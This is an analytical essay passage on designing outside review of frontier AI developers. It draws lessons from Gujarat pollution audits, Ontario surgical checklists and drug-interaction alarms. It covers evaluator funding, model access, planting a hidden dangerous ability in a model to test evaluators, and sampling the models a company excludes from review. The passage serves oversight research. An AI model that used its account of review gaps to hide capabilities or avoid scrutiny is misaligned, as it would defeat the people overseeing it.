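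Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI evaluations than for audits in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and some specialise in biology or cybersecurity. The state could still assign evaluators at random within each specialism. Even with only two qualified evaluators, random assignment would prevent a company from picking the more lenient one.

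Paying for independent investigations is also a practical problem. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An evaluator that relies on such gifts needs the company's goodwill to do its next investigation, even though the gifts don't make its findings wrong.

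Anthropic's proposal would replace direct payments with a common fund run by the state, much like the central pool in Gujarat. The fund would have to pay evaluators enough to do the work. If the state paid a flat $200,000 for an investigation that needs $400,000 of computing power, evaluators would have to run fewer tests or ask the company for help.

The experts instead propose adding a surcharge to audit fees and spending the money on CalCompute, a public computing service. This would make a thorough audit more expensive than a superficial one. A charge based on a developer's revenue could raise the same money without that effect.

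### Access to the model

Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports see nearly everything in them, since the company may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They receive each report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the report, the redactions and the way Anthropic handled the review, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But the policy doesn't guarantee them access to the models, so they may have to judge the company's reasoning without repeating its tests.

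Anthropic's proposal to California goes further, because it would give evaluators access to the most powerful models and to internal information. With that access, a second team could check a random sample of the first team's tests by repeating them with the same model, tools and amount of time. Anthropic's policy doesn't provide for such checks on its reviewers.

Backchecks would be less conclusive for AI models than for chimneys, because two competent teams can get different results from the same model. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative: whoever pays for a measurement secretly changes the thing being measured and checks whether the auditor reports the change. A regulator could do this by giving evaluators a model that another team has trained to hide a dangerous ability. Evaluators who repeatedly missed the ability could lose their licences, and because the regulator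 would know the right answer in advance, it could fairly link pay to accuracy.

### Checking what the company left out

None of this helps with a model that never reaches an auditor. Anthropic's risk reports must cover every public model, but they must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines it could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The policy doesn't have reviewers sample the models the company leaves out. Its yearly outside check on procedure could include how Anthropic makes these decisions, but it is limited to whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, not whether its judgements were right.

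A regulator could require each developer to keep a list of all its large training runs, significant model updates and internal deployments, and let auditors draw a random sample from those the company excluded from safety review. Computing bills would help auditors confirm that the list was complete.

When there are few cases, auditors have to sample a large share of them. Suppose a company excludes 20 models and updates from review in a year, and three of them should have been reviewed. An auditor who examines two at random has a 28% chance of finding at least one of the three. The chance rises to 60% with five and 89% with ten. Auditors should therefore probably examine about half of a developer's exclusions, briefly at first, and investigate further where the stated reasons look weak.

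### Who can act on a finding

Anthropic's outside reviewers can only publish their disagreement, whereas in Gujarat the regulator could close a plant that an auditor reported. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. Outside reviewers receive the report after that decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

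Under one stronger check, both the board and the trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk. This gives the trustees a veto when competitive pressure is likely to be greatest. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a "major role".

Anthropic's proposal to California would give outside findings more force. If an independent evaluation confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm, the Attorney General could ask a court to suspend the model's deployment, internal use or further development. The California experts would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A court is slower but better protects the company from a mistaken finding, so it makes sense to use emergency orders for a model already causing harm and courts for most other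 cases.

Most of these arrangements are still voluntary. Illinois's yearly audits don't begin until 2028, and they will only test whether a company follows rules it wrote itself. Anthropic can change or drop its external review by amending its own policy, and OpenAI chose to sign its contracts with outside evaluators. Both companies endorsed California's two September laws. Anthropic also supports the Massachusetts bill, which would be more burdensome, while OpenAI has backed a narrower version. From 7 December, California's legislators can introduce bills based on the experts' recommendations. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

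## When mandatory review also loses force, and when discretion does better

A mandatory review happens whether or not anyone wants it, but the reviewers may not take it seriously. If the trigger is broad, most cases will be harmless, and reviewers may stop looking hard for the few that aren't. A fixed rule can also waste the knowledge of experienced inspectors, who often have some idea where the problems are.

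### Surgical checklists in Ontario

A surgical safety checklist requires an operating team to stop and confirm basic facts, such as the patient's identity and the planned procedure, before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before leaving the operating room. The World Health Organization (WHO) developed a 19-item version and tested it in eight hospitals. In results published in 2009, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks, and from July 2010 Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist.

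This trigger is hard to evade in the ways that weaken other reviews. It applies to every operation, so nobody has to judge whether a case is eligible, and hospitals know how many operations they perform.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period ending three months before it introduced the checklist with another starting three months after, adjusting for differences between the patients.

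| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications within 30 days | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Readmissions within 30 days | 3.11% | 3.14% |

Chance could explain all three changes in outcomes. No hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths. Complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three.

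Yet Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% after that. The programme would have looked like a success from these figures alone.

The figures came from the operating teams' colleagues. In each hospital a coordinator, often a nurse in the room, decided whether the team had completed the checklist. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reported that Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted the near-perfect scores in an editorial. His doubt has some support, because a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory found that teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations.

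Other critics argued that Ontario's surgical teams had adopted the checklist grudgingly, or that the study had ended too soon to detect a benefit. The evidence on reluctance is mixed. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early were presumably keener, but they did no better than late adopters. Nearly all the hospitals ran some educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training. Except for the WHO's own study, those that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive training or a broader safety system.

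The objection about time is harder to dismiss. Urbach and colleagues got similar results with shorter and longer periods, but they couldn't observe effects that might take years to develop. The study also isn't evidence of erosion, because a checklist that made no clear difference in its first six months may have been weak from the start.

Replying to their critics later that year, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) argue in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that the early results were too good to be true. The items on the checklist could not together have halved deaths, and hospitals had been doing many of the checks for years. Studies that count only patients with a completed checklist are also biased, because teams skip it most often in emergencies, which excludes many of the patients most likely to die. A compulsory review can therefore have its worst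 coverage where the danger is greatest.

The Ontario results rule out anything close to a halving of deaths, but they are consistent with a smaller benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. A 20% reduction would have meant about 150 fewer deaths in the second period, a large benefit for a few minutes per operation.

Results elsewhere were better. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes a Scottish study in which deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar trend among other patients. Scotland introduced its checklist within a national safety programme, so the fall can't all be attributed to the checklist. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* contrasts Ontario with Peter Pronovost's earlier programme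 to prevent infections from catheters inserted into patients' veins. Infections in that programme fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use and were still at the lower level 16 to 18 months later, so a routine check can stay effective for more than a year.

Reviews of the whole literature don't settle the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies of the WHO checklist and found inconsistent improvement. *Safety of surgery* found that the meta-analyses agree on fewer deaths and complications but rated confidence in their results as critically low. On balance, a compulsory checklist probably helps if hospitals also train teams to use it properly. If the rule only requires a record of completion, hospitals can comply without changing much in the operating room.

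### Too many alarms

A trigger can also go off so often that reviewers stop responding. Suppose an organisation screens 10,000 cases, of which 1% are dangerous, and its screen flags 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. That makes 90 real alarms (100 × 0.90) and 990 false ones (9,900 × 0.10). Only about 8% of the alarms are real (90 ÷ 1,080), so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right about 92% of the time.

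Making the screen more sensitive would hardly increase the share of alarms that are real. Even if it caught all 100 dangerous cases, that share would rise only to about 9%. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% of the harmless cases would raise it to 48%.

A stricter screen usually misses more dangerous cases, though. Suppose one catches only 70 of the dangerous cases but wrongly flags just 99 harmless ones. With 1,000 hours, reviewers can spend almost six hours on each of its 169 alarms, compared with less than an hour on each of the looser screen's 1,080. Reviewers then find more dangerous cases with the stricter screen if the longer review is at least 1.3 times as likely to recognise one.

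Prescribing software that warns hospital staff when a patient's drugs may interact dangerously has this problem. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German, reports that intensive care staff override about 90% of these warnings, and that 84% of the overrides seem appropriate because the warnings concern minor risks.

Most of this overriding is therefore sensible, but the rest is worrying. Out of 100 warnings, staff would accept 10, rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14. Even if they were right to accept all 10, they would have overridden 14 of the 24 warnings they should have accepted. This is a rough estimate, since the two percentages may come from different hospitals.

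Researchers in nine Dutch intensive care units showed doctors only the warnings about high-risk drug combinations. The units adopted the new system one after another, in random order. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave high-risk combinations 12% less often with the new system, after adjustment (95% confidence interval, 5% to 18%). Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff more often properly monitored those who received a high-risk combination.

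The trial is good evidence that a short list of serious warnings can change what doctors do. It is weaker evidence that removing minor warnings makes doctors heed the serious ones, because four of the nine units had not used interaction warnings before. In those units, the trial compared a few warnings with none.

A narrow trigger doesn't guarantee that people will comply either. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of pharmacy alerts, describes one study of alerts for eight dangerous pairs of drugs. Pharmacists dispensed these pairs 21.3 times per 10,000 prescriptions before the alerts and 14.7 times afterwards, so more than two-thirds of the problem remained. The research on prescribing alerts is also generally poor; *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that most studies failed to meet its quality criteria.

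How many false alarms an organisation can tolerate depends on who receives them. Kaiser Permanente's alerts about deteriorating patients were wrong about as often as those in the invented example, but nurses with no other patients screened them first.

The objection is also weaker when there are few cases. An AI developer that releases or updates a few dozen models a year can review every one. Automatic monitoring of what those models do during training and internal use is more like prescribing software, because it could easily raise more alarms than the staff can read.

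### What inspectors in Gujarat knew

Some of the best evidence in favour of discretion comes from the Indian state where researchers had tested independent auditors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied how the state's pollution regulator chose which plants to inspect. Their experiment covered 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit experiment. In the year before their experiment began, the average plant received about 1.2 inspections, and around 40% received fewer than the rules required.

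The researchers gave the regulator enough resources to carry out the prescribed minimum number of inspections at a random half of the plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the field-experiment research network J-PAL, reports that each of these plants was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each remaining quarter, or about three a year on average. Inspectors could not choose which plants received the extra visits.

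The number of inspections at these plants roughly doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Some plants also received a reminder letter. Among those that did not, about 60% of pollution readings were within the legal limits under ordinary inspection and 62% with the extra visits, a difference that chance could explain (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*).

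The likely reason is that the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections that inspectors chose themselves. The regulator often did nothing about lesser violators, and frequently did nothing even about extreme ones. The supplement's figures imply that after a reading more than five times the limit, the regulator took no action at about 70% of the points where it could have acted, compared with about 85% after a reading within the limit. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which plants were in the experiment, so special leniency towards those plants doesn't explain the weak result.

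Duflo and colleagues estimated the value of discretion with a model in which the regulator gets an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and directs its inspections where they will reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's key parameters. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

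That factor of three depends on the model, including the assumption that the regulator was trying to reduce pollution. Inspectors continued to choose their ordinary visits during the experiment, so it never took discretion away. But the experiment did directly find that the added inspections had a small effect, which fits the estimate. Inspectors did much better than chance, but that is a fairly low standard, and the paper also concludes that the regulator had poor information about plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

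### Discretion over others and over oneself

Gujarat supports giving discretion to inspectors, not letting companies decide when their own work needs a review. Suppose inspectors can visit 20 of 100 plants, and 10 of the 100 are heavy polluters. Random visits would find two of the ten on average. If inspectors choose which plants to visit, and three in ten of those plants are heavy polluters, they find six. The plants know their own emissions better than any inspector does, but if they decided among themselves which 20 to open, the ten heavy polluters would stay out and the visits would find none.

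Delegation theory suggests that superior knowledge doesn't help if the person deciding is badly biased. The plants have a reason to use their knowledge to avoid detection, because they, unlike an inspector, have to pay for the filters that a bad reading makes necessary.

People with discretion over others can still be biased. American bank supervisors, for example, were often slow to use their discretion, and J-PAL notes that pollution regulators may be tempted to pursue personal goals. The Gujarat findings support letting an outside auditor with secure funding choose which of an AI company's models to examine closely, but they don't support letting the company choose.

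### Combining rules with judgement

A rule can guarantee every case a minimum of scrutiny and let reviewers add to it but not reduce it. The Gujarat experiment comes close to testing such a minimum, because it added guaranteed inspections to discretionary ones. The result suggests that a high minimum, such as three visits a year to every plant, would take a lot of inspectors' time for a small gain in compliance, at least under a regulator that so often takes no action.

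A low minimum is easier to defend. It prevents any plant from counting on being ignored, and random visits give the regulator a fair picture of plants it would otherwise neglect. The minimum also sacrifices fairly little pollution reduction. Suppose a regulator has 100 inspections, and each reduces pollution by 3 units if inspectors choose the plant and by 1 if the plant is picked at random, in line with the estimate from Gujarat. Assigning ten at random lowers the total reduction from 300 units to 280, or about 7%. The true loss would probably be smaller, because inspectors would give up their least promising visits first.

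There is less direct evidence for the second half of the design, which lets deciders add scrutiny but not remove it. The argument for it is mainly about incentives. A biased decider who can only add scrutiny may waste reviewers' time, but can't use that power to hide a dangerous case.

Another way to combine a broad trigger with careful review is to take a quick look at every alarm and fully review only those that remain. In the earlier example, suppose reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of the 1,080 alarms, which takes 360 of their 1,000 hours, and dismiss 80% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real ones. That leaves 81 dangerous cases and 198 harmless ones, so 29% of the remaining alarms are real, and reviewers have more than two hours to examine each one. The stricter screen would have flagged only 70 dangerous cases.

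Kaiser's system worked much like this, though its results can't be credited to the nurses' screening alone. But the quick look in a tiered system is itself a discretionary decision, and a tired or biased reviewer can dismiss nearly everything. The people who do it should therefore come from outside the project under review, and someone else should repeat it on a sample of the alarms they dismissed.

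Random samples of cases below the threshold help test the trigger. Random backchecks were part of the package that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful, and the random inspections in the later experiment let researchers judge how well inspectors chose their targets. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare dangers. The broad screen in the example misses 10 dangerous cases among the 8,920 it doesn't flag, and a random sample of 100 has only an 11% chance of including any of them.

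Reviewers can improve those odds by sampling mostly from just below the threshold. If five of the ten missed cases are among the 500 closest to the threshold, a sample of 100 from that group has about a two-thirds chance of including at least one. Some of the sample should still come from the remaining cases, because a dangerous case can look entirely harmless.

Sampling can also show whether a mandatory review has become a formality. Ontario could have sent outside observers to a random selection of operations instead of relying on hospitals to report their own compliance. Surgical teams would probably have been more careful while being watched, so the results would have overstated compliance somewhat. Even so, 50 observed operations would normally have been enough to tell a hospital that completed the checklist 98% of the time from one that completed it 39% of the time, as the Dutch hospital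 did.
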